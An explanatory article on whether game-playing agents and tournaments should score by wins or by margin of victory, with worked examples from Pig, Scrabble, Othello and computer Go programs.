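# Win rate or margin of victory: how the scoring objective changes what a game-playing agent optimises and how strong it appears

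## What it means to play for the win or for the margin

Many games, including Go, Scrabble, Othello and most card games, end with both a winner and a score. A player in these games can try to win as often as possible or to finish as many points ahead as possible. The two aims call for different moves often enough that anyone who runs a tournament, builds a game-playing program or computes ratings has to choose between them. The choice affects both how an agent (a person or program that picks moves) plays and how strong it looks next to its rivals.

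The *result* of a game is a win, a draw or a loss. A player's *win rate* is the share of games won, counting a draw as half a win. A player's *own score* is the number of points that player makes. The *margin of victory*, or just *margin*, is a player's final points minus the opponent's, so the loser's margin is negative. A higher own score doesn't always mean a larger margin. A player who wins 80–75 has a higher own score than one who wins 60–30, but a margin of 5 rather than 30.

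A *utility function* assigns a value to each possible outcome, and an agent that has one picks moves to maximise the average value. For chess, *Diversifying AI* (2023), a paper on DeepMind's self-taught program AlphaZero, sets the values at 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Maximising that average also maximises the win rate, because the win rate, counting a draw as half a win, is the average plus one, divided by two. If the utility is the margin instead, a win by 30 is worth as much as thirty wins by 1, and one loss by 30 cancels out those thirty wins.

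Take two strategies that each play many games against the same opponent.

| Strategy | When it wins | When it loses | Win rate | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% of games, by 2 points | 40% of games, by 10 points | 60% | −2.8 |
| B | 40% of games, by 12 points | 60% of games, by 3 points | 40% | +3.0 |

The mean margins are 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8 for A and 0.4 × 12 − 0.6 × 3 = 3.0 for B. After a hundred games, A has won 60 and is 280 points down, while B has won 40 and is 300 points up. A player who protects every small lead, and who gambles when behind because a loss by 10 is no worse than a loss by 1, will produce a record like A's.

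Suppose a scoring system counts both wins and margin by paying the margin plus a bonus of *W* points for each win. A then averages 0.6*W* − 2.8 and B averages 0.4*W* + 3.0, which are equal at *W* = 29. The system still favours one strategy over the other, B if the bonus is smaller than 29 points and A if it is larger.

An agent that is meant to win can pursue the margin of victory as a *proxy objective*, a quantity that stands in for the real goal because it is easier to measure or learn from. Margin correlates with winning but is not the same thing. Game programmers often rely on such proxies, and Oregon State University teaches its students that a good formula for judging unfinished positions should correlate strongly with the actual chances of winning.

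### Training, evaluation and ranking

People often conflate three things when they discuss what a program "plays for". The *training objective* is the quantity its builders made or trained it to maximise. The *evaluation measure* is the quantity by which they or others compare finished agents, and it may differ from the training objective. The *ranking rule* turns the results of many games into an order of players. Even organisers who agree on the measure can rank players differently. One may add up each player's margins over the whole event, while another counts the opponents each player beat on total margin. A player with a few enormous victories does well only under the first rule.

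A single project can use different measures to train its program, select new versions and rate their strength. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) trained a Go program on points, promoted a new version only if it won at least 55% of its games against the current best, and charted the versions by Elo rating. A rough understanding of self-play, tree search and Elo ratings helps show where the result or the margin enters such a project.

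In *self-play* training, a program learns from games against copies or past versions of itself (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). *Beyond Games* (2023) points out one advantage, which is that the program always meets an opponent of comparable skill who also improves as training goes on. AlphaZero is the standard example. It starts from random settings and plays itself, and after each game the training procedure labels the positions with the outcome. A neural network then learns to predict, from each position, that label and the moves that a deeper search preferred. The procedure doesn't require the label to be a win or a loss. If the builders label positions with the final margin, the same network learns to predict points, and the program will choose moves by predicted points.

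*Monte Carlo tree search* chooses moves by exploring many continuations and averaging their values. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) divides each round of the search into four phases. The program follows moves through the part of the game tree it has already stored, preferring those that have done well or that it has seldom tried. It then adds a new position, plays on from there to get an outcome, and passes that outcome back to every position along the path. (AlphaZero uses its network's prediction instead of playing on.) When time runs out, the program plays the move with the best average. The objective determines which outcomes are averaged. Galván and Simpson (2021), in *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees*, ran the search on the tile-laying board game Carcassonne with two kinds of outcome: +1, 0 or −1 for the result, and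 the difference between the players' scores, which they describe as more informative. Suppose two candidate moves led to the records of A and B above. Averaging results would give them +0.2 and −0.2, so the search would play A. If the same search averaged margins, the values would be −2.8 and +3.0, and it would play B.

An *Elo rating* is a number for playing strength, on a scale where the difference between two ratings predicts the expected result. For players with ratings $R_1$ and $R_2$, the first player's expected result, with a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

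$$E_1 = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_2 - R_1)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. After a game, the rating changes by $K(S_1 - E_1)$, where $S_1$ is the actual result, $E_1$ is the expected score, and $K$ is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. Against the common opponent, A's 60% corresponds to a rating about 70 points above the opponent's, and B's 40% to one about 70 points below. An Elo list would therefore put A about 140 points ahead of B, however many game points B scored, because the formula doesn't include them.

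### When the two aims agree

In a finite, deterministic game with perfect information, a player who plays perfectly for the margin also secures the best result that anyone could force from that position. Deterministic means that there are no dice or shuffled cards, and perfect information means that both players always know the whole position and its history.

The proof uses the *minimax* rule, which assigns a value to every position by working backwards from the end of the game. University of Washington's *CSEP 573 Notes 3* (2025) state it in three lines:

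- a finished game has its known value;
- where the player is to move, the position is worth the highest value among the positions that can follow;
- where the opponent is to move, it is worth the lowest.

Let the value of a finished game be the player's margin, and let *m* be the value that the rule gives to the current position. Perfect margin play guarantees the player at least *m*, whatever the opponent does, and the opponent can hold the player to at most *m*. The value *m* can be positive, zero or negative.

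- If *m* is positive, the player is certain to finish ahead, and no result is better than a win.
- If *m* is zero, the player is sure of at least a draw. The opponent can prevent anything more, so no strategy could have forced a win.
- If *m* is negative, the opponent can force a win, and no strategy could have guaranteed even a draw.

In each case perfect margin play forces the best result that is there to be forced. ∎

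The argument works because a larger margin never gives a worse result, and taking the highest or lowest of several values depends only on their order. *Games and Utility* (2012), an MIT course handout, states the general principle that in deterministic minimax, any transformation that preserves the order of the outcomes also preserves the players' choices.

The converse does not hold. A player who plays perfectly for the result may give points away, because a win by 1 and a win by 40 have the same value. A move that gives away points without changing who is expected to win is called a *slack move*. A perfect margin player never makes one, but a perfect result player can make them throughout a won game without lowering its utility. If perfect play were available, margin would therefore be the safer objective, since it would secure both the best result and the best margin.

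But the proof assumes that the game involves no chance and that play is perfect. It no longer holds if either assumption is dropped.

### Chance: the dice game Pig

When a game involves chance, the player has to average over the possible outcomes, and an average depends on the size of the values as well as their order. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give an example in which one option leads to 0 or 40 and the other to 20 or 30. A player who assumes the worst compares 0 with 20 and takes the second option. Squaring all four numbers keeps their order, so this player compares 0 with 400 and still takes the second option. If a fair coin decides the outcome instead, the second option is better before squaring, averaging 25 against 20, but the first is better afterwards, averaging 800 against 650. According to MIT's handout, the only transformations that are sure to preserve choices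 based on averages are those that multiply every value by the same positive number and add a constant. Reducing a margin to a win or a loss is not such a transformation, so it can change which option is better.

Pig, a dice game for two, shows the effect in actual play. The first player to reach 100 points wins. On each turn, a player rolls a die repeatedly and may hold at any time to bank the sum of the rolls. Rolling a 1 ends the turn and loses that turn's points, but not those already banked.

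The familiar rule in Pig of holding at 20 maximises the expected points in a turn. With *t* points so far in the turn, another roll loses them all one time in six and otherwise adds 4 on average, so the expected total after one more roll is (5/6)(*t* + 4). That is more than *t* when *t* is below 20, equal to it at 20 and less than it above 20. The rule yields an average of 8.14 points a turn, according to *A non-iterative algorithm for generalized Pig games* (Crocce and Mordecki, 2018).

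Now suppose a player has 70 banked and 20 in hand, and the opponent stands on 99. The rule for points says to hold. But the opponent then wins with any roll except a 1, so holding wins at most one time in six. (The true figure is about 11%, because after the opponent's 1 the player still has to find ten more points.) The alternative is to keep rolling until those ten points arrive. Let *q*(*n*) be the chance of gaining at least *n* more points before a 1 comes up. It equals 1 when *n* is zero or less, and otherwise

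$$q(n) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{r=2}^{6} q(n-r)$$

This gives *q*(1) = 5/6 and, step by step, *q*(10) ≈ 0.59, so rolling on wins about 59% of the time on this turn alone. A player who rolls until ten more points arrive ends the turn with 18.7 on average, compared with the 20 already in hand. Rolling on therefore gives up 1.3 expected points but makes winning more than five times as likely.

Neller and Presser (2004), in *Optimal Play of the Dice Game Pig*, were the first to describe the best strategy for the whole game. Write *P*(*i*, *j*, *k*) for the chance that the player to move wins with *i* points banked, *k* points in hand and an opponent on *j*. If *i* + *k* is at least 100, the chance is 1. Otherwise

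$$P(i,j,k) = \max\begin{cases} 1 - P(j,\, i+k,\, 0) & \text{(hold)}\\[4pt] \frac{1}{6}\bigl[1 - P(j,i,0)\bigr] + \frac{1}{6}\sum_{r=2}^{6} P(i,j,k+r) & \text{(roll)} \end{cases}$$

except that at the start of a turn, with *k* = 0, the player must roll. The line for holding banks the points and hands over the die, after which the player wins whenever the opponent does not. The line for rolling averages over the six faces. One complication is that positions can recur, since two players who both roll a 1 are back where they started, so the values depend on one another in a circle. Neller and Presser dealt with this by value iteration: start from guesses, apply the equation to every position, and repeat until the numbers settle.

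*Playing Pig Optimally* (2020), an account of their work, reports that the resulting strategy is close to "hold at 20" only while both scores are low. Once either player has a high score, the player rolling should try to win on the current turn. In between, the boundary between rolling and holding is irregular. Presser drew it in *Pig Visualizations* as a surface and as a slice for an opponent on 30 points. In that slice, a player far behind should take larger risks and a player well ahead should bank sooner. Against a hold-at-20 player, the optimal player wins 58.7% of games when going first and 52.2% when going second, or about 55% with alternating starts. The advantage is modest because collecting points quickly is also a good way to win for much of the game.

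Points in a turn, however, measure a player's own score rather than the margin. An earlier paper, *Optimal minimax strategy in a dice game* (Crocce and Mordecki, 2009), compares winning with margin proper by solving Pig with a target of 200 under two payoffs. In one version a win is worth 1, and in the other the loser pays the winner the difference between 200 and the loser's score. The rules are otherwise the same. Under the payoff for winning, the optimal player never stops short of the target once the opponent has 187 or more, and becomes more cautious when the opponent is far behind. Under the margin payoff, a player whose banked points plus points in hand come close to the target keeps rolling whatever the opponent's score. The likely reason is that holding gives the opponent another turn, which on average reduces the eventual margin by several points. A player who only wants to win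 can ignore that reduction when the game is already quite safe.

Even when chance affects the result, playing for the win and playing for the margin can favour the same strategy. Suppose a strategy's margins follow a bell curve. Its win rate then depends on the mean margin divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the margins spread. If two strategies have the same spread, the one with the higher mean margin also wins more often. If their spreads differ, it may win less often. A strategy with a mean of +5 and a standard deviation of 20 wins about 60% of its games, while one with a mean of +3 and a standard deviation of 5 wins about 73%. When the mean is negative, a wider spread raises the win rate. At a mean of −5, a standard deviation of 20 gives a win rate of about 40%, compared with 16% for a standard deviation of 5. A player trying to win therefore has reason to gamble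 when behind and play safe when ahead, but a player who cares only about the mean margin has no reason to do either.

### Fallible play

Go and Othello have no dice or hidden information, so the proof would apply to them if they were played perfectly. No one plays either game perfectly on a full-sized board, so it doesn't apply in practice.

The first case is an opponent who makes mistakes. A player in a lost position has two moves. The quiet move loses by 1 point against any reply. The other sets a trap, which loses by 20 if the opponent sees through it and wins by 5 if not. Minimax on margins picks the quiet move, because it assumes the best reply. Minimax on results scores both moves as losses, so it ranks them equally. But if this opponent misses the trap 30% of the time, setting it wins 30% of games while the quiet move wins none, even though the trap lowers the mean margin from −1 to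 −12.5. The proof still holds, since a loss was the best result the player could force, but it doesn't cover wins that depend on an opponent's mistakes.

Opponents who play suboptimally can be modelled with the same mathematics as dice. According to the University of Washington's notes, minimax is often too pessimistic against such opponents. The notes replace the lowest value at the opponent's turn with an average, weighted by how likely each reply is. The choice of move can then depend on the size of the values as well as their order.

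The player's own mistakes matter at least as much. A perfect margin player in a won position wins however the opponent plays, so for such a player the conflict arises only in drawn and lost positions. For a player who makes mistakes, it can arise in won positions too. Suppose a simple move wins by 3 points for certain, while a complicated one wins by 15 if the player gets the follow-up right, which happens 85% of the time, and otherwise loses by 10. The complicated move is much better for points, with a mean margin of 11.25, but it lowers the chance of winning from 100% to 85%.

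Game programs are fallible in this way. A Monte Carlo tree search cannot follow every line to the end, so it averages over a sample of continuations, many of which contain errors by one or both sides. The search therefore evaluates Go as if it were a game of chance, and its choice of move can depend on whether it averages wins and losses or margins of victory.

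## Scrabble and Othello: how tournament rules count points

In Scrabble, two players draw lettered tiles from a bag and take turns building words on a shared board. Rare letters score more, some squares double or triple a word's value, and using all seven tiles in one turn earns a bonus. Steven Haskell won the first British National Scrabble Championship in 1971 under rules now known as high score Scrabble, which were popular with British tournament players in the 1970s and 1980s. The organisers ranked players by their total points over the whole event, regardless of their opponents' points or who won each game.

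A player could therefore lose every game and still finish in the top half. Someone who lost three games 480–500, 450–470 and 430–440 would have 1,360 points, while someone who won three games 350–300 would have 1,050.

### Why high score players left the board open

Every word on a Scrabble board gives the next player something to build on. A player who wants to win may block the board once they are ahead, by placing words so that the opponent can't reach the most valuable squares. Under high score rules, the opponent's points hardly hurt the player, and blocking the board lowers both players' scores.

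Suppose a player can score 24 points with a word that closes the board or 22 with a word that opens a line to a triple-word square. On the closed board, each player expects to score 20 on their next turn. On the open board, the opponent scores 45 on the triple-word square with a word that opens another line, where the player expects to score 38.

| Choice | Player's points | Opponent's points | Margin |
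|---|---|---|---|
| Close the board | 24 + 20 = 44 | 20 | +24 |
| Open the board | 22 + 38 = 60 | 45 | +15 |

Opening the board adds 16 points to the player's own score but reduces the margin by 9. The opponent faces similar choices and has the same reason to keep lines open, so the two can cooperate without discussing it. The opponent is still a rival for the title, but in a field of 100, the open board worsens the player's position against that one rival while improving it against the 98 others.

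High score players also had more reason to wait. A player who was one letter short of a very high-scoring word could spend several turns trying to draw that letter, while in a game played to win, the opponent would use those turns to pull ahead or block the spot. Phil Appleby scored 1,049 in a high score game in 1989. The highest score in the official British records is 712, set by David Webb in 2008, long after tournaments had stopped using high score rules. The gap is consistent with these incentives, though two extreme games are weak evidence about ordinary ones.

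The World English-Language Scrabble Players Association (WESPA) sets the rules for international play. In its current code of conduct, WESPA (2026) requires players to compete "without cheating, collusion, or manipulation of results" and to play to the best of their ability. Players who agreed to leave lines open for each other would presumably break that code, although under high score rules it was good play to leave them open without any agreement.

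### Match play: wins first, then spread

British tournaments later switched to match play, which is now the usual format. Organisers rank players by games won and break ties by *spread*, the sum of a player's margins over all games. A 500–350 win adds 150 to the winner's spread and subtracts 150 from the loser's.

Published results usually give both the win-loss record and the spread. The *SPC 2025 Division 1 Standings* (2025), from the Scrabble Players Championship, list them in separate columns. When Lewis Mackay won the 2026 British Matchplay Scrabble Championship, the Association of British Scrabble Players gave his record as 17–6 (+1274), an average margin of about 55 points a game. His 520–357 win over Brian Po in the last game contributed 163 points to that spread.

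A player's own score now matters only through the margin, as the treatment of unused tiles in WESPA's *Game Rules* (2021) illustrates. When one player runs out of tiles and the bag is empty, organisers may add twice the value of the opponent's unused tiles to that player's score, which WESPA recommends, or add their value to that player's score and subtract it from the opponent's. If the player who finishes has 400 points, and the opponent has 380 and holds tiles worth 8, the first method gives 416–380 and the second 408–372. The margin is 36 either way, so match play organisers can use either method. In a high score event, the first method would give each player 8 more points than the second.

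The following table shows four players from a larger Scrabble event with five rounds. None of them played each other.

| Player | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Wins | Spread | Own points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +12 | +25 | +8 | −140 | +15 | 4 | −80 | 1,890 |
| Ben | +60 | −20 | +45 | −10 | +95 | 3 | +170 | 2,010 |
| Cal | +30 | +40 | −35 | +22 | −17 | 3 | +40 | 2,140 |
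| Dee | −15 | +210 | −8 | +130 | −12 | 2 | +305 | 2,080 |

Match play ranks the players Ana, Ben, Cal, Dee, using spread only to separate Ben from Cal. Ranking by spread alone gives Dee, Ben, Cal, Ana, and high score rules give Cal, Dee, Ben, Ana. Each rule has a different winner, and Ana, who wins under match play, comes last under the other two.

The earlier system of margin plus *W* points per win can produce yet another winner. Dee comes first if *W* is below 135, Ben if it is between 135 and 250, and Ana if it is above 250. Match play is equivalent to setting *W* so high that no spread can make up for having one fewer win.

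It isn't obvious which of the four played best. Ana won four games by only 60 points in total, and slightly different tiles could have reversed any of them. Dee lost three games by a total of 35 points and won two by a total of 340, possibly against weak opponents. If the organisers capped both winning and losing margins at 100 points per game, Dee's spread would fall from 305 to 165, and Ben would lead on spread with 170.

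### How Othello counts wins and discs

Othello is played on an eight-by-eight board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player places a disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line, then flips the trapped discs. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* define the object as having the majority of discs at the end, so scores of 33–31 and 60–4 both fully achieve it.

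Championship standings follow the same principle. Under the World Othello Federation's *World Othello Championships Rules* (2019), a win earns one point and a draw half a point, and players are ranked by points. Disc counts matter only when players are level, and even then organisers combine them with a measure of how strong the opponents were. The first tie-break is the Brightwell Quotient,

$$BQ = D + C \times S$$

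where *D* is the number of discs the player scored over the tournament, *S* is the total number of points that the player's opponents scored in the tournament, and *C* is 6 for the world championship. Take two players with 9 points each from 13 rounds. One has 480 discs and opponents who scored 90 points between them, for a quotient of 480 + 540 = 1,020. The other has 500 discs and opponents with 85 points, for 500 + 510 = 1,010. The player with fewer discs ranks higher. If the quotients are also equal, the organisers compare discs alone, and after that they can flip an Othello disc.

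When everyone plays everyone else once, a player's opponents together have all the points in the tournament except the player's own. Two players who are level on points therefore have the same *S*, and their quotients can differ only through their disc counts.

The World Othello Federation's *Confederations Othello Championships* (2024), recommended rules for continental events, keep the same order: points, then the Brightwell system, then discs.

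#### Empty squares

A game of Othello can end before the board is full if neither player has a legal move. At the world championship, the World Othello Federation gives the empty squares to the winner, so the two scores add up to 64. A player who scores *d* discs then has a margin of *d* − (64 − *d*) = 2*d* − 64, so ranking players by total discs or by total margin gives the same order if they have played the same number of games.

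Under the United States Othello Association's *Tournament Rules*, however, players score only the discs on the board, except that a player who eliminates every opposing disc gets 64–0. Suppose one game ends 40–10 with 14 empty squares and another ends 44–20 on a full board. Under the American rules, the winner of the second game has more discs but a smaller margin, 24 against 30. Under the world rules, the winner of the first game also gets the 14 empty squares, so the score becomes 54–10, which beats the second game in both discs and margin.

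#### Ratings

Disc counts have no effect on Othello ratings. According to the World Othello Federation's *FAQ*, organisers submit the score of each game along with a symbol for a win, loss or draw, but the rating program uses only the symbol. A game mistakenly entered as a 30–34 win still counts as a win. The federation collects the scores in case a future formula needs them.

Because the program ignores scores, it can't rate a player who has lost every game. Wins and losses alone don't show whether that player is 100 or 1,000 rating points below the opponents. Disc counts would at least distinguish someone who keeps losing 31–33 from someone who keeps losing 5–59.

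### Solving an endgame for the result or for the discs

Near the end of an Othello game, a program can work out either whether perfect play leads to a win, loss or draw, or the exact disc difference it leads to. Finding only the win, loss or draw takes less computation because the search can skip more moves.

Most such programs use *alpha-beta search*, a faster way to compute minimax values. The search keeps a window between the margin that one player has already secured elsewhere in the tree and the margin to which the other player can already hold them. It drops a line of play as soon as that line can no longer end inside the window. The window must start at −64 to +64 to find the exact difference, but it can start at −1 to +1 to find only the result. A draw is then the only result inside the window, and any score outside it is a win or a loss.

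Suppose Black has three moves, White has three replies to each, and the game then ends.

| Black's move | Black's margin after each reply | Margin if White replies best |
|---|---|---|
| A | +6, +10, +14 | +6 |
| B | +8, +12, +4 | +4 |
| C | +10, +16, +20 | +10 |

A search for the result tries A first and stops after three final positions, because Black wins after every reply. A search for the exact margin has to continue, since B or C might be better than A's +6. It checks all three replies to B, the last of which holds Black to +4, and then all three replies to C. In total, it examines nine positions to establish that C wins by 10.

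A better order of moves helps the exact search. If it starts with C, it finds that Black can get +10. It can then drop A after the reply that leaves +6 and B after the reply that leaves +8, so it examines five positions in total. It still needs more than three because it must prove both that Black can get at least 10 and that White can prevent more, whereas showing that Black wins requires proving only that Black can get more than zero.

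The same reasoning gives a general count. If each player has *b* moves at every turn, *d* turns remain (with *d* even), and the search always tries the best move first, it examines

$$\text{exact margin: } 2b^{d/2} - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{forced win: } b^{d/2}$$

final positions. With eight moves a turn and twelve turns left, that is 524,287 against 262,144. So the saving is about half when the moves are in perfect order. In practice it can be much larger, because a program doesn't know the best order in advance. An exact search is slow until it finds the best move, while a search for the result can stop at any winning move, as it did in the example with three positions against nine. In this model, two more turns multiply the work by eight. An eightfold saving would therefore let a program know who wins two turns before it could know by how much.

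Othello offers another shortcut. An opponent can never flip a disc in a corner, and other discs become permanently safe as the edges fill up. Once a player has 33 safe discs, that player is certain to win, so a search for the winner can stop, but a search for the exact disc difference has to continue.

The saving disappears when the position is a draw. The program must then prove that neither player can force a win, which takes the same two proofs as finding any exact score. These proofs also establish the exact score, since a draw can only be 32–32.

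A program that looks only for the result saves time but can finish with fewer discs. In the example it would play A and win 35–29, although C wins 37–27. A is a slack move that takes two discs off the player's tie-break total. In a lost position the program could lose by far more than necessary, because it treats 31–33 and 0–64 as equal. The natural remedy is to find the result first and then use any remaining time to calculate the exact margins of the moves that achieve it. This matches the federation's rankings, which count wins first and discs second.

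#### When a draw or a loss is good enough

Some Othello championship rules change the result that a player needs. In certain single games, such as the third-place playoff at the world championship, the higher-ranked player can either choose a colour, in which case the opponent wins if the game is drawn, or let the opponent choose and win a drawn game instead. A program that would win a drawn game needs to prove only that it can get a margin of zero or better, so one proof is enough even for a drawn position.

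In small continental championships with nine or ten players, the World Othello Federation recommends two-game semi-finals in which total discs break a tie on points. A player who wins the first game 40–24 can lose the second 25–39 and still go through by 65 discs to 63. If the second game ends 24–40, the totals are equal and the higher-ranked player goes through. The player still has to reach a threshold in the second game, but it is now a margin of −16 instead of zero. A program could move its search window to match without needing more computation. If it kept the window around zero, it could not distinguish a loss that wins the semi-final from one that doesn't.

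#### The result under perfect play

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) uses a computer search to prove that Othello ends in a draw if both players play perfectly. (On the smaller four-by-four and six-by-six boards, the second player wins.) Proving a draw requires showing only that each player can avoid losing, so the proof neither needs nor gives the exact disc difference in every position along the way.

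Perfect players would therefore finish 32–32 whether they aimed to win or to maximise their margin. The player who took the option to win drawn games would always win.

### Why federations use margins as a tie-break

The most practical reason for counting points is that tournaments have too few rounds to separate everyone by wins. *The World Championships of 2025* (Freiburghaus, 2025) reports 93 players at that year's Othello championship. For a field of that size, the 2019 rules prescribe thirteen rounds under the Swiss system, which pairs players with similar records. If no game is drawn, a player can finish with any of 14 totals, from 0 to 13, so at least seven players must share a total. Draws raise the number of possible totals to 27, but even if all of them were used, at least four players would be level. Margins can separate most of these players without another game, and they have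 more to do with how well people played than tossing a disc to break the tie does.

Margins also give players something to play for once the winner is clear. A Scrabble player who is 150 points behind with a few turns left can still reduce the deficit, and the leader can still increase it. WESPA forbids resigning except in an emergency. Even then, the opponent wins by their current lead plus 50 points, or by 50 if that is more, so a player who resigns when 150 behind loses by 200. The ABSP has applied WESPA's rules at all its rated tournaments since 2011, and *A Helpful Guide to WESPA Game Rules v5.1* introduces the current version to young players at an international level.

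At the Othello world championship, a player who runs out of time loses the game, but both players get two extra minutes and play on to determine the score. The opponent receives at least a 33–31 win. If the same player runs out of time again, the score becomes 64–0.

When margins affect the standings, players can try to manipulate them. A Scrabble player who arrives too late to play a game loses it by 100 points, so someone who expects to lose by 200 could benefit from being late. WESPA lets the tournament director increase the margin if the lateness looks strategic. Directors can also deduct points from a player's total margin for unethical conduct. If they eject a player for cheating from an event that isn't a round robin, each of that player's past opponents gets a win by at least 150 points.

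### Mismatches and unnecessary risks

The main objection to spread is that it depends on whom a player happens to meet. One game against a beginner can add more to a player's spread than several good wins against strong opponents, and players have little control over their pairings. In the first round of the Othello championship, organisers draw opponents for past semi-finalists at random from the rest of the field, so one may face a serious contender and another a newcomer. Spread also rewards running up the score, a practice that has critics in team sports.

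The Brightwell Quotient partly corrects this, unlike spread in Scrabble. If a player beats a newcomer 60–4 and the newcomer finishes the tournament with 3 points, the game adds 60 + 6 × 3 = 78 to the player's quotient. If another player beats a strong opponent 36–28 and that opponent finishes with 9 points, the game adds 36 + 6 × 9 = 90. The narrow win counts for more, although it brought in 24 fewer discs.

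A tie-break can also encourage a player who is ahead to take risks. Suppose a Scrabble player is leading by 50 points near the end of the last round. Winning would tie the player on wins with a rival who has already finished, and the player needs to win by more than 90 to pass the rival on spread. A safe move guarantees a win by 50 and second place. A move that opens the board wins by more than 90 half the time, wins by a smaller margin 30% of the time and loses the other 20%. Opening the board raises the chance of first place from zero to 50% but lowers the chance of winning the game from 100% to 80%, so the player should do it if only the title matters.

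The same gamble makes much less sense early in a tournament. The player doesn't yet know whether spread will be needed to break a tie, and no amount of spread can make up for a lost game. A player who takes such risks in the second round is probably overvaluing margin.

Organisers can avoid the problem by having tied players play again. Under the 2019 world championship rules, the top four players after thirteen rounds qualify for the semi-finals, but if fourth and fifth are level on points, they play a further game for the place. Similar games follow if third is level with sixth, second with seventh or first with eighth. Discs can still eliminate a player, because if fourth, fifth and sixth are level and third is ahead of them, only fourth and fifth play off, and the sixth player is out on the quotient. For most continental championships, which last two days or less, the World Othello Federation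 recommends no such games. The top two go straight to the final, so opponents' records and disc counts can decide who reaches it.

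## Go programs from 1993 to AlphaGo: from expected score to winning probability

Go tournaments normally count only wins, but most Go programs written before 2006 chose their moves by expected points. Programmers then switched to choosing moves by the chance of winning. Their programs became stronger and began to win by the smallest possible margin.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19×19 but often 9×9 in early computer research. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Under the Chinese-style rules that most programs use, players get a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point they surround. Black moves first, so White receives extra points called *komi*,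 and Black has to lead by more than komi on the board to win. Komi is often 7.5, and the half point rules out draws. Bouzy's *Monte-Carlo Tree Search (MCTS) for Computer Go* gives the example of a 9×9 game in which Black has 44 points and White has 37. Komi raises White's total to 44.5, so White wins by half a point.

### Averaging the scores of random games

Bernd Brügmann's Gobble (1993) was the first Go program to choose moves by playing random games. It played many almost random games from the current position to the end, then rated each move by the average final score of the games that included it, whether the move came first or later.

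Bouzy and Helmstetter, in *Developments on Monte Carlo Go*, describe a simpler method, the basis of their two programs, Olga and Oleg. The program tries each legal move, finishes the game at random many times, and picks the move with the highest average score. The only knowledge of Go it needs is a rule against filling its own eyes. Without that rule, no group would be safe and the random games would not end.

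The scores of these random games have a standard deviation of about 45 points on a 9×9 board for most of the game. Oleg could play 10,000 of them in a second, and averaging that many reduces the standard error to 45/√10,000 = 0.45 points.

Bouzy and Helmstetter also evaluated their programs by margin. They reported the mean margin between two versions and left out the win rate, because the programs were designed only to maximise the score. The margin was also a more sensitive measure of the difference in strength. Margins between versions had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the mean over 100 games had a standard error of about 1.5 points. In one match the mean margin was 4.0 points, or 2.7 standard errors above zero. If the margins were normally distributed, the same superiority would give a win rate of about 60.5%, which is only 2.1 standard errors above 50% after 100 games.

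### Chen's argument: a dollar a point or a tournament

Programs that didn't use random games also played for points. They estimated how much territory each side would end up with and searched for moves that increased the difference. Chen (2004), in *Maximizing the chance of winning in searching Go game trees*, called this approach inherently flawed. It would make sense in a match played for a dollar a point, but in a tournament a win by one point is as good as a win by a hundred.

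Chen's example was a loss by his own program, Go Intellect, in the FOST Cup computer tournament. Playing Black, Go Intellect was about 20 points ahead and could have practically guaranteed the win by protecting a threatened group. It played elsewhere because that seemed to gain more territory, and White later killed the group and won. Like the complicated move in the earlier example of fallible play, this choice risked an almost certain win for more points.

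Programmers had a practical reason to use territory all the same. Suppose that group *i* lives with probability $p_i$ and is worth $A_i$ points, with $A_i$ negative for the opponent's groups. If a dead group's area goes to the other side, the expected score is

$$E = \sum_i (2p_i - 1)A_i$$

The program can calculate the expected score by evaluating each group separately and adding up the results. It can't do this for the chance of winning, because whether a 10-point group matters depends on what happens to the others. Even if the groups' fates are independent, five unsettled groups have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of outcomes, and the program has to add up the probabilities of the ones in which it wins.

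Chen tested an experimental version of Go Intellect that maximised the chance of winning. It worked well when the board had no unsettled fights, but otherwise it was slightly weaker than the regular version because it couldn't estimate the probabilities accurately enough. Two smaller changes helped. One gave more weight to defensive moves when the program was probably winning, and more to attacks when it was probably losing. The other kept the territory score but added 10 points if the estimated chance of winning was above 99% and subtracted 10 if it was below 1%.

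Chen also suggested a smoother version that adds *k*(*P* − ½) to the expected score, where *P* is the chance of winning and *k* is a constant. This is the earlier system of margin plus *W* points per win, with *k* in place of *W*, so the debate over which objective to use was partly about how large the win bonus should be.

### The switch in 2006

Random games removed much of the difficulty that Chen had run into. Each ends with a winner as well as a score, so a program can count wins as easily as it can average points. Calculating the share of random games won requires no separate estimate for each group, though that share isn't the true chance of winning against a competent opponent.

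Gunnar Farnebäck's program MonteGNU took an intermediate approach and divided the mean score by its standard deviation. This ratio determines the win rate when scores follow a bell curve. In *MonteGNU. Stat questions*, Farnebäck (2006) acknowledged that the scores of random games don't follow a bell curve, but thought the ratio had a good chance of being useful.

Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone, one of the first programs to apply Monte Carlo tree search to Go, used both objectives within a short time. In the version Coulom describes in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, the value of a simulated game is its score. But Cazenave writes in *Playing the Right Atari* that the version that won the 9×9 tournament at the 2006 Computer Olympiad used the percentage of random games won. MoGo, which soon overtook Crazy Stone on 9×9 boards, gave each simulated game a value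 of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, Wang and Gelly call this "much more robust" than the territory score, but they don't report a test of the difference.

Coulom also doesn't report a match between a version that averages scores and one that averages wins. His paper gives Crazy Stone's results against other programs, including a 61% win rate against Bouzy's Indigo. The slides for a talk, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* (Coulom, 2007), give the rule of picking the move with the best winning rate and list the program's tournament successes. Crazy Stone and MoGo also improved in other ways during this period, so their tournament results can't show how much the new objective contributed.

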